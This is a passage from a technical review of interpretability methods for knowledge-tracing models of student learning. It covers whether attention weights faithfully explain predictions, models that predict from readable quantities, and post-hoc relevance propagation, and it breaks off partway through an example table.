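The weight α(j) does not depend on whether the student answered exercise j correctly. The mark enters the state h(j), but α(j) is computed only from the texts of exercise j and the exercise being predicted. If one student got exercise 4 right and another got it wrong, exercise 4 has the same weight for both when the network predicts their answers to exercise 20. A reader who uses the weight to explain a prediction therefore has to add the mark, and conclude that a student will succeed because she solved exercise 4 or fail because she did not, though nothing guarantees that the network uses the mark that way.

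Second, each weighted state also contains information about earlier exercises. The state after exercise 4 depends on exercises 1 to 3 as well, and the states after exercises 5 to 19 retain some information about exercise 4. A large α(4) therefore weights the student's history through exercise 4, although the chart shows it beside exercise 4 alone.

A small example shows the size of the problem. A right answer counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, and each state is half the previous state plus the new answer. A student who answers right, right, wrong therefore has the states 1, 1.5 and −0.25. With attention weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the weighted sum is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.9 × (−0.25) = 0.175, which the function σ turns into a 54% chance of a right answer.

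Each answer enters the sum through its own state and through any later state that retains part of it. The second answer contributes 0.2 through its own state. Half of it remains in the third state, which adds 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so its true coefficient is 0.65. The first answer has a coefficient of 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.425. Only the last answer has a coefficient equal to its weight, because no later state contains it.

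| Exercise | Answer | State after it | Attention weight | True coefficient | Chance of success if this answer were reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.425 | 34% |
| 2 | +1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 25% |
| 3 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 88% |

Exercise 2 matters almost three quarters as much as exercise 3, and reversing the answer to it would cut the predicted chance of success from 54% to 25%. Yet its weight is less than a quarter of exercise 3's. The weights also point to the wrong outcome. A teacher who multiplies them by the answers and adds the results gets 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.6, which would mean a 35% chance of success. She would then have a convincing explanation for a predicted failure, although the model narrowly predicts success.

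Anyone can recover the true coefficients in the toy model. In EERNN and EKT, the gates change with every input, so the fraction of an answer carried from one state to the next varies, and the error could be in either direction.

### Attention without a recurrent network

Self-attentive knowledge tracing, or SAKT, avoids both problems. Pandey and Karypis (2019), in *A Self-Attentive model for Knowledge Tracing*, dropped the recurrent network altogether. SAKT computes a query vector q from the next exercise, and a key k(j) and a value v(j) from each past exercise together with its mark and its position in the sequence:

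α(j) = exp( q·k(j)/√d ) / Σ exp( q·k(m)/√d ), summing over all past exercises m

output = Σ α(j)·v(j)

Here d is the number of entries in each vector. The key includes the mark, so a right and a wrong answer to the same exercise can get different weights. Each value comes from only one answer, so the weight on exercise 4 applies to that exercise alone.

The weights still don't measure influence, because even a large weight on v(j) adds little to the output if v(j) is close to zero. SAKT also computes five sets of weights in parallel, called heads, and mixes their outputs, so a chart with one number per past exercise can't show all the weights.

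Pandey and Karypis checked the weights on simulated students, whose 50 exercises came from five hidden concepts. They added up the weights for each pair of exercises over all students and linked each exercise to those with which it had the largest totals. The links grouped the exercises perfectly by hidden concept. Most of exercise 22's weight, for instance, was on exercise 5, far back in the sequence. Like the test of EKT, this test shows that the weights can identify related exercises, but it does not measure how much a prediction depends on those exercises.

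Pandey and Karypis give a few hand-picked examples from real ASSISTments data. Some look sensible. To predict the answer to a question on ordering integers, for example, SAKT put 0.61 of its weight on an earlier question about ordering positive decimals. Another example is harder to interpret. To predict the answer to a question on scale factors, SAKT put 0.99 of its weight on a wrong answer about dividing fractions, which is a related topic but was also the student's most recent answer. The weights on the three answers before it rise steadily with recency, from 0.000001 to 0.001.

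Recency may explain much of SAKT's accuracy as well. Without its attention block, SAKT predicts from the last answer alone. Removing the block lowered AUC only from 0.848 to 0.837 on the 2009–10 ASSISTments data, but from 0.734 to 0.634 on a dataset from a 2017 competition. Part of the 0.837 score may come from the duplicated rows that the *pyKT* benchmark exposed, since the last row is sometimes the same answer under another label.

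Ghosh, Heffernan and Lan (2020), in *Context-Aware Attentive Knowledge Tracing*, re-implemented SAKT and got much lower scores: 0.752 on the 2009–10 data and 0.721 on the 2015 data, where Pandey and Karypis had reported 0.854. SAKT did worse than deep knowledge tracing on all four of their datasets. Their own model, attentive knowledge tracing or AKT, did better than both. It makes the weights fade with distance:

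s(j) = exp( −θ·D(j) ) × q·k(j)/√d

α(j) = exp( s(j) ) / Σ exp( s(m) )

D(j) is the distance back to exercise j, and θ is a decay rate that the network learns. AKT calculates the distance by multiplying the number of steps back to exercise j by the share of similarity that falls on the exercises in between. Suppose a student does one exercise on prime numbers, then eight on Venn diagrams, then another on prime numbers. The first exercise is nine steps back, but if the Venn diagrams have a share of 0.2, the distance shrinks to 1.8.

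The decay multiplies the similarity score, so a past exercise's score moves towards zero as the exercise gets older. Its weight can still rise, because a score of zero gives exp(0) = 1 before the division. For example, if one past exercise is similar to the new one (score 2) and another is dissimilar (score −1), their weights without decay are 0.95 and 0.05. If both are so old that the decay factor is 0.1, the weights become 0.57 and 0.43. The dissimilar exercise has gained weight by getting older, which a teacher would be unlikely to guess from a chart of "fading" attention.

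Fading helps prediction. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced it with the usual way of marking positions, the AUC on the 2015 data fell from 0.783 to 0.727. They suggest that a student's answers depend mostly on a short stretch of recent work. In their example, three heads work on different time scales. One spreads its weight over the previous 20 answers, and another concentrates on the last three to five. When a student switches between two concepts, most of the weight goes to earlier exercises on the current concept. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that teachers could use such links to choose questions for a student to practise again.

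But AKT has both problems that SAKT avoided. It computes queries and keys from the questions alone because this worked better, so the weights do not depend on the marks. A separate encoder also mixes each answer with the ones before it before AKT applies the weights.

| Model | What determines the weight | Does the weight depend on the old mark? | Does the weighted item contain earlier answers? |
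|---|---|---|---|
| EERNN and EKTA | Similarity of the exercise texts | No | Yes |
| SAKT | Match between the new exercise and an old exercise with its mark | Yes | No |
| AKT | Match between questions, adjusted for distance | No | Yes |

Ghosh and colleagues also tried AKT without the encoders, so that each weighted item held a single answer. The AUC fell from 0.835 to 0.827 on the 2009–10 data and from 0.783 to 0.733 on the 2015 data. Making the weights easier to interpret therefore reduced accuracy very little on the first dataset but a lot on the second.

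Another variant shows how little researchers demanded of these charts. In *RKT*, Pandey and Srivastava (2020) adjust SAKT's weights to include how closely two exercises are related and how long ago the student did the earlier one. They measure the relation by how similar the exercises' texts are and by how strongly success on one goes with success on the other across students. They call both SAKT and RKT "highly interpretable" and illustrate this with one student, who RKT predicts will fail a question on quadratic equations. RKT puts more weight than SAKT does on an earlier question on the same topic, which she got wrong. The two networks therefore explain the same history differently. Pandey and Srivastava prefer RKT's explanation because it makes more sense to a reader, but this only makes it plausible and doesn't show that it is faithful.

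### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language-model researchers had already debated whether attention weights explain predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that classify texts or answer questions about them. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

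For the first point, Jain and Wallace compared the weights with two measures: the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input, and the change in output after removing the word. They scored agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. For recurrent networks, agreement with gradients was weak, at about 0.37 on film reviews and around 0.1 on sorting posts about hockey from posts about baseball. For a simple network that encodes each word separately and then averages, it was about 0.65 on both tasks. They suspect that the recurrent states cause the weak agreement, because, as in the toy calculation, each state may contain information from every word in the text while the chart assigns its weight to one word.

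To test the second point, they kept a trained network's states fixed and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by at most 0.01, and frequently found them. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", but the network's prediction was the same. In some cases, such as hospital notes on patients with diabetes, where a few words determine the prediction, changing the weights did change the output.

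Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the comparison with other measures convincing but objected to the substituted weights. A network computes its attention weights with parts that are trained together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace inserted weights that no trained network had produced and chose them separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction may have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second does not refute the first.

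"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes four tests of whether attention weights can explain a prediction. The simplest is to train the network with all attention weights equal. This hardly changed the score on two news tasks, and the paper drops those tasks because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The second test trains the same network from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary. The weights were stable on one sentiment task, but for patients without diabetes they varied so much that the large differences Jain and Wallace had found there looked less impressive.

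The third test checks whether the weights carry information that another model can use. Wiegreffe and Pinter took the attention weights from the recurrent network and imposed them on a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. For the fourth test, they trained whole networks to reproduce the original's predictions while keeping their attention weights as different as possible. They found such networks, but the weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately. Imposing these weights on the simpler network also gave poor results, as the table shows. The scores are F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found. A perfect score is 1.

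| Weights imposed on the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentiment of sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Except on the anaemia dataset, the original weights were much more useful than the substitutes, so training had put something meaningful into them. This is good evidence that attention weights aren't arbitrary, but it is a weaker answer to Jain and Wallace, because weights can mark generally informative words without showing what drove a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter largely concede this. They distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, and say their results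 are a reason to hesitate before treating attention weights as the one faithful explanation.

Later work narrowed the dispute but did not settle it. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train the same kind of imitator for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the imitator did not produce different weights on either task. Substitute weights seem easiest to find when the network reduces a long input to a single yes-or-no score, as Wiegreffe and Pinter had noted.

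### Where this leaves student models

Knowledge tracing has that form, since it turns dozens of past answers into one probability. EERNN and EKTA also apply their weights to recurrent states, the design for which Jain and Wallace found the weakest agreement. SAKT is closer to their averaging network, so its weights have a better chance of being faithful. These expectations still need to be tested on student data. Unlike the language models, EKTA computes its weights as cosine similarities between exercise texts, which may matter because an imitator could not change the weights for one student without changing them for every student who did the same exercises.

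EERNN predicted about as well without its attention mechanism until students had done about 40 exercises, and the average student in that dataset did 66. For much of a typical student's record, then, the attention weights may give a teacher little information beyond what the model's latest state already contains.

Papers on student models still offer charts of attention weights. *Advanced Knowledge Tracing* describes the network that won the task of predicting end-of-unit test answers in a 2023 data-mining contest, and presents the network's attention weights as a basis for targeted support. *KTCF* (2026) lists attention heat maps among the standard explanations in knowledge tracing and cites the known objections to them.

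Padi, Morampudi and colleagues came close to a direct test in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (September 2026). They extracted attention weights from deep student models, including SAKT and AKT, and planned to compare them with attributions from a tree-based model. But the attention weights were for individual past answers, while the tree model's attributions were for features such as response time and recent accuracy. The two could be compared only on five broad themes, and they abandoned the comparison because a correlation between two rankings of five items means little. Random rankings of five items reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about one time in nine.

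Comparing explanations within one network would avoid this problem. The software that Padi and colleagues released also computes a gradient-based attribution for the deep models, so one could test whether the past answers with the largest attention weights are also the ones the same network's prediction is most sensitive to. This would repeat Jain and Wallace's first experiment with student data, and deletion tests could then check both rankings.

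## Models whose predictions are computed from readable quantities

Some models compute each prediction from a few named numbers, such as the student's ability and the exercise's difficulty. The network can process the student's history in any way, but it must reduce the result to these numbers, which a short formula then turns into the prediction. Anyone can check that last step by hand, whereas a chart of attention weights does not show what the rest of the network does with the weighted items. Checking the formula does not establish whether the numbers measure what their names suggest.

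### Ability minus difficulty

Many of these formulas come from item response theory, which test designers have used since the 1950s. In its simplest version, each student has one ability θ, each exercise has one difficulty b, and the logistic curve σ turns the difference into a probability:

chance of a right answer = σ( θ − b )

A student whose ability equals an exercise's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A student with an ability of 1 has a 62% chance on an exercise of difficulty 0.5 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. That does no harm, because students and exercises keep their order. The theory treats ability as fixed, which suits an exam better than a term of practice.

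Yeung (2019), in *Deep-IRT*, used a neural network to supply an ability that changes as the student works. The model is the key-value network with two extra output layers. One computes the difficulty β from the exercise's vector. The other computes the ability θ from the student's state and the exercise's vector together. Both numbers lie between −1 and 1, and the prediction is:

p = σ( 3θ − β )

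Without the factor of 3, no prediction could exceed σ(2), or 0.88. For a student with an ability of 0.4 and a difficulty of 0.5, the model computes 3 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.7 and predicts a 67% chance of a right answer.

An ability of 0.2 and a difficulty of −0.1 also give 0.7. The earlier pair describes a fairly able student and a hard exercise, while this one describes a weaker student and an easy exercise. Ordinary item response theory can distinguish these cases because it uses the same ability value for a student on every exercise. In Deep-IRT, the ability layer also takes the exercise as input, so a student's ability value can change from one exercise to the next and include part of the exercise's difficulty.

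Yeung's own check suggests that Deep-IRT may move some of a question's difficulty into its estimate of the student's ability. The check covered 131 questions from a Hong Kong mathematics app whose publisher had labelled each question easy, medium or hard. The difficulties from ordinary item response theory correlated at 0.96 with the share of students who got each question wrong, and those from Deep-IRT correlated at 0.56. With the publisher's labels, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.08. Yeung raises the possibility that Deep-IRT's difficulties are the more accurate ones, but a shift of difficulty into ability would produce the same pattern.

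Deep-IRT's ability estimates can also move in implausible directions. In a chart of one student's first 50 answers, her estimated ability at solving longer equations rose after she got one wrong and fell while she was solving shorter equations correctly. Adding the formula made little difference to accuracy, since Deep-IRT's AUC was within 0.003 of the plain key-value network's on all five datasets.

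Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpretability of Deep Sequential Knowledge Tracing Models with Question-centric Cognitive Representations*, took the idea further with a model called QIKT. It adds up three scores:

p = σ( α + β + ζ )

The score α comes from a recurrent network that processes the individual questions, and β comes from one that processes only their concepts. The third score, ζ, combines the concept-level state with the next question. The formula adds the three scores without trained weights. If α is 0.8, β is 0.4 and ζ is −0.7, the sum is 0.5 and the predicted chance is 62%.

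According to the published formulas, α and β depend only on the student's history. If a different question came next, with a ζ of −1.5, the chance would fall to 43% while α and β stayed the same. So when QIKT predicts that the same student would succeed on one next question and fail on another, only ζ differs, and ζ mixes the student's knowledge with the question's difficulty. A teacher can't tell from the three scores whether the question is hard or the student is weak at it.

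QIKT limits how much one score can offset another, because each score is also trained to predict the answers on its own. As evidence of interpretability, Chen and colleagues show the model's estimates for one student on six concepts over 50 questions. An estimate falls after repeated wrong answers and rises after repeated right ones, as a running average would.

A model can output a quantity with a readable name without using it to make predictions. *RegKT* (Girard, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) adds an ability number to deep knowledge tracing and trains it to match the student's ability under item response theory. The network computes this number and its predictions separately from the same hidden state. Overwriting the number would therefore not change any prediction, so it does not explain the predictions. The extra training target did improve accuracy, raising AUC from 0.741 to 0.772 on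 the 500 most-used ASSISTments exercises.

### Three features and a small classifier

In Deep-IRT and QIKT, only the last step is readable. A teacher can see that an ability of 0.4 led to the prediction but not why the ability is 0.4. Minn, Vie and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Knowledge Tracing*, made the whole calculation readable by doing without a neural network. Their model uses the exercise's concept and three features:

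- skill mastery, which is the mastery estimate from Bayesian knowledge tracing;
- ability profile, which is the number of the group, out of seven, whose success rates across all concepts are most like the student's (the program reassigns students after every 20 answers);
- problem difficulty, a level based on the share of students who got the exercise right on their first attempt.

A small Bayesian classifier combines them. For each feature value, it stores how common that value is before right answers and before wrong ones, and it multiplies these shares. The numbers in this example are invented:

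| Evidence | Share among right answers | Share among wrong answers | Effect on the odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point for this concept | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.33 to 1 |
| High mastery estimate | 0.6 | 0.3 | doubles them |
| Ability profile 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | none |
| Hard exercise | 0.1 | 0.3 | divides them by 3 |
| Product | 0.0084 | 0.0054 | 1.56 to 1 |

The predicted chance of a right answer is 0.0084 / (0.0084 + 0.0054), or 61%. It would be 82% without the information that the exercise is hard. A teacher can see from this how much each piece of evidence contributed, and she can trace the mastery estimate back to individual answers.

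The feature names can still mislead. The difficulty level is the success rate multiplied by ten, so nine in ten students get a "difficulty 9" exercise right. "Ability profile 4" is only a group number, which readers can't interpret without a description of the students in that group. The program learns the links between features from correlations in the records, although Minn and colleagues call its explanations causal. The arrows in its diagram run from the answer to the features, so reading them as causal would imply that a right answer makes the exercise easy.

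The model's AUC was 0.797 on the 2009–10 ASSISTments data and 0.767 on the 2012–13 data, compared with 0.721 and 0.713 for deep knowledge tracing. On Algebra 2005, a set of records from an algebra tutor, it scored about 0.85 against 0.784. Most of this advantage came from a feature for exercise difficulty, which deep knowledge tracing did not have. Without that feature, when both models used only the concepts, the readable model scored 0.715, 0.696 and 0.734, slightly below deep knowledge tracing on the ASSISTments data and clearly below it on Algebra 2005.

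*Enhanced Interpretable Knowledge Tracing for Students' Performance Prediction with Human-understandable Feature Space* (Minn and Nkambou, 2025) replaced the group number with two success rates, the student's rate on the current concept and her rate on exercises of similar difficulty. Both can be understood without further description. AUC also rose slightly, to 0.801, 0.773 and 0.848, which is rare when a feature is made easier to read.

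### Multiplying a chance for each concept

When a student fails an exercise that requires two concepts, a single ability score cannot show which concept caused the failure. *DIKT* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate chance of success for each required concept and multiplies them.

The first part of the model is opaque. An attention network and a recurrent network turn the student's history into a hidden state. From this, the model estimates how much "effective learning duration" T the student has built up on each concept, and a growth curve turns T into a mastery estimate m. An exponential term then lowers m to represent forgetting:

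m = exp( −λ·Δτ ) / ( 1 + exp( −α·γ·(T − β) ) )

Here α and β set the steepness and position of the curve, γ is a constant, λ is the rate of forgetting and Δτ is the idle time. If α is 0.5, β is 0.4 and γ is 10, a T of 0.6 gives 0.73 before forgetting. If λ is 0.2 and Δτ is 0.5, forgetting reduces this to 0.66. The inputs are only exercises, concepts and marks and include no times, so the model infers both durations, T and Δτ. They are not in minutes, so a teacher cannot use them to work out how long a student should practise.

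A prediction network then takes the mastery estimate, the exercise's vector and the concept's vector, and returns a chance of success p(j) for each required concept j. The last step is simple:

prediction = p(1) × p(2) × …

blame score for concept j = 1 − p(j)

If the chances are 0.9 for fractions and 0.5 for slopes, the prediction is 0.45 and slopes has the higher blame score, 0.5. Within the model, the score correctly identifies the skill where improvement would raise the prediction most. Adding 0.1 to the chance for slopes raises the prediction to 0.54, while adding 0.1 to the chance for fractions raises it only to 0.50. But the chance for slopes also depends on the exercise, so a hard exercise can give slopes a high blame score even for a student who is good at slopes.

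Wu, Chen and colleagues tested DIKT on three datasets. As a variant, they replaced the product with a network that predicts the answer directly.

| Dataset | Students | Answers | AUC, best rival model | AUC, DIKT | AUC, DIKT without the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009–10 | 4,217 | 346,860 | 0.8016 | 0.8272 | 0.7487 |
| ASSISTments 2017 | 1,709 | 942,816 | 0.7645 | 0.7925 | 0.7372 |
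| Algebra 2005 | 574 | 809,694 | 0.8408 | 0.8485 | 0.7953 |

There are two reasons to be careful with these scores. First, the printed formulas compute α, β and λ from the hidden state after the last answer in the sequence, although the model has to predict answers throughout it. A program that followed the formulas literally would use later answers to predict earlier ones, which would inflate the AUC. Second, the results for the model's variants are strange. On the 2009–10 data, removing only the penalty that makes predictions rise with mastery lowered the AUC to 0.678, further than removing the mastery estimates altogether, which lowered it to 0.764.

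The evidence for interpretability is a handful of charts. One shows mastery estimates staying between 0 and 1 and changing smoothly, but the formula guarantees that range and training penalises abrupt changes. Training also pushes every student's first estimates towards zero, so a low early estimate is weak evidence of low mastery. Another chart shows the blame scores for one exercise, with concept 31 scoring highest. Raising the mastery estimate for concept 31 increased the predicted chance of success, while raising the estimate for concept 57 had almost no effect. This shows that the model's predictions respond to its own mastery estimates. None of the charts compares a blame score with what a student could do, and Wu, Chen and colleagues leave assessment by experts to future work.

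### Which concept is to blame

The prediction of 0.45 could also come from a chance of 0.5 for fractions and 0.9 for slopes. A network that computed these values would make the same prediction for the exercise but give fractions the highest blame score. Training compares only the product with the student's mark, so no number of answers to exercises that require both concepts can show which network is right, and both networks would have the same AUC on those exercises. Statisticians say that the data do not identify the two factors. But a teacher who followed the blame scores would set practice on slopes with one network and on fractions with the other.

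Exercises that require only one concept can distinguish the two cases. If the student does ten exercises on fractions alone, the first network predicts about nine right answers and the second about five. Nine right answers would be about 40 times as likely under the first network as under the second.

Exercises with two concepts can also be enough if they come in the right combinations. Suppose a student gets 45% right on exercises that combine fractions and slopes, 72% on fractions and decimals, and 40% on slopes and decimals. If the chance of getting an exercise right is the product of the chances for its two concepts, the square of the chance for fractions is 0.45 × 0.72 / 0.40 = 0.81. The chances are therefore 0.9 for fractions, 0.5 for slopes and 0.8 for decimals. Without the exercises on slopes and decimals, chances of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.96 would fit equally well. Marking each step of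 a solution separately would measure the chances more directly.

These remedies work less well in DIKT than in the arithmetic because the chance for a concept also depends on the exercise. A student's results on fractions-only exercises restrict the chance for fractions in a combined exercise only to the extent that the network treats the two kinds of exercise alike.

Many questions in the standard datasets involve a single concept. Chen and colleagues report averages of 1.197 concepts per question in the 2009–10 ASSISTments data, 1.364 in Algebra 2005 and 1.015 in a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions from a 2020 competition, so at least 80%, 63% and 98% of the questions, respectively, have only one concept. The network can therefore learn from many students how each concept behaves alone. This helps less with a student whose failures most need explaining because she has met slopes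 only in combination with fractions.

Researchers could test the blame scores on existing records by finding students who failed an exercise involving two concepts and checking how they did on their next exercises on each concept alone. If the scores are right, students should do worse on the concept with the higher blame score. Tutoring software could also collect this evidence by giving students one short exercise on each concept after such a failure.

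The way students practise can also make other named quantities hard to determine from data. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) reports that a model's forgetting rate can be recovered exactly when researchers design the practice schedule, but not from ordinary observational records. A model may therefore predict well even if its "forgetting rate" parameter does not measure how fast students forget.

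### Past answers as probability distributions

*Explainable Knowledge Tracing via Probabilistic Embeddings and Pattern-based Reasoning* (Wu, Xu and Zhang, 2026) explains predictions using short runs of past answers instead of concepts. Its model, PLKT, represents each answer by a set of Beta distributions. A Beta distribution describes an uncertain number between 0 and 1. It has two positive parameters, a and b, and its mean is a / (a + b). The distribution gets narrower as the parameters grow. Beta(4, 1) and Beta(80, 20) both have a mean of 0.8, but the probability that the number is below 0.5 is about 6% under the first and almost zero under the second.

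The distributions do not correspond to named concepts, although they resemble mastery estimates with uncertainty attached. They are positions in a learned vector, like the numbers in any other hidden state.

PLKT combines the distributions by taking a weighted average of their parameters, with weights from a small network. Wu, Xu and Zhang call this operation logical conjunction (the "and" of logic), but it is better described as averaging. With equal weights, Beta(8, 2) and Beta(2, 8) combine into Beta(5, 5), which has a mean of 0.5. But if two statements have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the probability that both are true can't exceed 0.2. Repeated evidence also doesn't add certainty, since Beta(8, 2) combined with itself is still Beta(8, 2).

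The prediction takes four steps:

1. PLKT forms every run of one, two, three or more consecutive answers, up to a limit of three to six depending on the dataset, and averages the distributions in each run.
2. It builds two reference points for the next question, one for a right answer and one for a wrong answer.
3. It measures how far each run is from each reference point, and gives nearer runs more weight.
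4. It compares the weighted average distances. If the runs are closer to the reference point for a right answer, it predicts success.

This example has two runs of the same length, with invented distances:

| Run | Distance to "right" | Distance to "wrong" | Weight for "right" | Weight for "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| B | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.62 |

The average distance is 1.27 to "right" and 1.69 to "wrong", so the predicted chance of a right answer is σ(1.69 − 1.27), or 60%. Without run B the prediction would rise to 73%, so B is evidence for failure. But for a student who is predicted to succeed, the published chart shows only the weights for "right", and B would look like weak support for success. Showing both sets of weights, or the effect of removing each run, would avoid this mistake.

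The full model adds a second set of weights, which an ordinary neural network computes from the whole history. Distances don't explain these weights, which make up about 41% of the total at the setting that worked best on three of the four datasets where Wu, Xu and Zhang varied it. Leaving them out lowered the AUC by 0.017 to 0.041, so a school could have a more readable version of PLKT if it accepted this modest drop.

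PLKT had the highest AUC on all five datasets, against twelve other models.

| Dataset | Answers per question | AUC, best rival model | AUC, PLKT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra 2005 | 3.5 | 0.9281 | 0.9645 | 0.036 |
| Bridge 2006 (algebra tutor) | 14 | 0.8087 | 0.8534 | 0.045 |
| ASSISTments 2009–10 | 26 | 0.7754 | 0.8116 | 0.036 |
| ASSISTments 2012–13 | 52 | 0.7687 | 0.7849 | 0.016 |
| Junyi (online mathematics) | 709 | 0.7172 | 0.7226 | 0.005 |

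PLKT's gains are largest where each question has few student answers. The model receives each question's difficulty, calculated from the share of students who got it right. If that calculation included the test students, the share for a question with only three or four answers would reveal much of the answer to be predicted. Wu, Xu and Zhang give unobserved questions a neutral difficulty, which suggests that they used only the training students, but they do not say so. They attribute the small gain on Junyi to its short records and single-concept questions. Recalculating the difficulties from training students alone would show whether the test students' answers contributed to the gains.

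Wu, Xu and Zhang illustrate PLKT's interpretability with two Junyi students. One is about to answer a counting question, and the largest weights fall on her earlier right answers in addition and subtraction. A question on telling the time also gets noticeable weight, which they attribute to its being recent and involving arithmetic. The explanation is plausible, but they chose it after seeing the weight. She had also answered all four of her earlier addition and subtraction questions correctly, so a simple count of right answers would have supported the same prediction. They describe PLKT's interpretability as superior without measuring it.

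### What readability costs in accuracy

In 2016, the extended Bayesian model of Khajah and colleagues, which is readable throughout, matched a neural network, deep knowledge tracing, on average, but not on every dataset. It scored lower on the ASSISTments data (0.83 against 0.86) and college engineering (0.75 against 0.76), and higher on simulated students (0.80 against 0.75) and Spanish exercises (0.846 against 0.836).

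*When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* (Gervet, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) widened the comparison to nine real datasets and included logistic regressions. The regressions performed best on datasets of moderate size and on those with very many answers per student, while deep knowledge tracing performed best on large datasets.

Since then, models with readable quantities have usually matched or beaten opaque ones in the papers that introduce them. These are the scores on the 2009–10 ASSISTments data:

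| Model with readable quantities | Its AUC | Deep knowledge tracing, same paper | Best other neural model, same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-IRT (2019) | 0.817 | 0.816 | 0.816 |
| Interpretable Knowledge Tracing (2021) | 0.797 | 0.721 | 0.767 |
| QIKT (2023) | 0.788 | 0.754 | 0.786 |
| Enhanced Interpretable Knowledge Tracing (2025) | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.767 |
| PLKT (2026) | 0.812 | 0.740 | 0.775 |
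| DIKT (2026) | 0.827 | 0.756 | 0.802 |

Scores are comparable only within a row. Deep-IRT scored 0.817 in Yeung's paper, 0.747 in the QIKT paper and 0.727 in the PLKT paper, because the papers prepare the data differently. Even within a row, the models may receive different information about each exercise, and researchers tend to tune their own model more carefully than the ones they compare it with.

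Changing only the last step of one model is more informative. Chen and colleagues did this with QIKT by removing the formula that adds the three scores. The AUC rose by 0.001 on the 2009–10 data, and fell by 0.008 on Algebra 2005 and by 0.001 on the competition data. Together with Deep-IRT's near tie with the key-value network, this is good evidence that a readable last step reduces predictive performance by almost nothing. The effect of making the whole calculation readable is less clear. Interpretable Knowledge Tracing was 0.030 ahead of attentive knowledge tracing, which also uses information about individual exercises, on the 2009–10 data. It was 0.010 behind on the 2012–13 data and about level on Algebra 2005.

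Readable models can also take more work to build. Khajah and colleagues found that the most important addition to their model was forgetting on the ASSISTments data, the grouping of exercises on the simulated data, and differences in ability on the engineering data. Researchers had to devise and build each addition, while the same neural network was used on all the datasets. *Automated Search Improves Logistic Knowledge Tracing* describes the same problem for logistic regressions, which researchers often rebuild by hand for each subject and each kind of software. It proposes having a program search for the features instead, and reports better accuracy than deep learning. A school that buys such a model would still need someone to check that the selected features make sense to its teachers.

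## Explaining an opaque model after training

If a school already uses software built on an opaque network, or wants the accuracy that such networks reach on large datasets, the explanations must be post-hoc. Layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME and SHAP produce attributions, other methods search for counterfactuals, and language models can turn the results into sentences. These methods do not change the model's predictions, so they do not reduce its accuracy. But every method relies on assumptions that a teacher cannot see in the finished chart.

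### Sharing a prediction out backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a prediction among the numbers that produced it, working backward layer by layer until every past answer has a share. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) applied it to deep knowledge tracing in *Towards Interpretable Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing*. They trained a long short-term memory network with a hidden state of 256 numbers on 325,637 answers from 4,151 ASSISTments students.

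Such a network combines numbers in two ways, and each needs its own rule. In a weighted sum, unit j multiplies each input a(i) by a weight w(i,j), adds the results and adds a constant b(j), which gives a total z(j). The unit's relevance R(j) then goes to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

share of input i = R(j) × w(i,j)·a(i) / z(j)

Suppose two inputs contribute 0.6 and 0.2, the constant is 0.2, and the unit has a relevance of 0.5. The inputs receive 0.30 and 0.10, and the constant's 0.10 is discarded. If the constant were −0.3, the total would be 0.5 and the inputs would receive 0.6 and 0.2, which add up to 0.8, more than the unit's relevance of 0.5. Lu and colleagues also add a tiny number to the total, because the shares would otherwise become very large when the contributions nearly cancel out.

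The other operation is multiplication by a gate. The network updates its stored memory C like this:

C(t) = f·C(t−1) + i·N

Here N is the new content, and the gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much old memory and new content get through. In each product, all the relevance goes to the content and none to the gate. Lu and colleagues justify this by arguing that the gate already set how much of the content to keep in the forward calculation.

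With this rule, an explanation can leave out an answer that strongly affected the prediction. Suppose a student's earlier right answers have left 1.0 in memory. Her next answer is wrong, which lowers the gate f from 0.9 to 0.2 and adds no new content, so the memory falls to 0.2 instead of 0.9. The wrong answer has removed most of the evidence for success, but the rule gives it zero relevance because it acted only through a gate.

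Lu and colleagues illustrate the method with a student who had answered seven questions. The network put her chance of correctly answering the next question, on subtraction, at 0.746.

| Question | Concept | Answer | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Addition | right | 0.15 |
| 2 | Addition | right | 0.17 |
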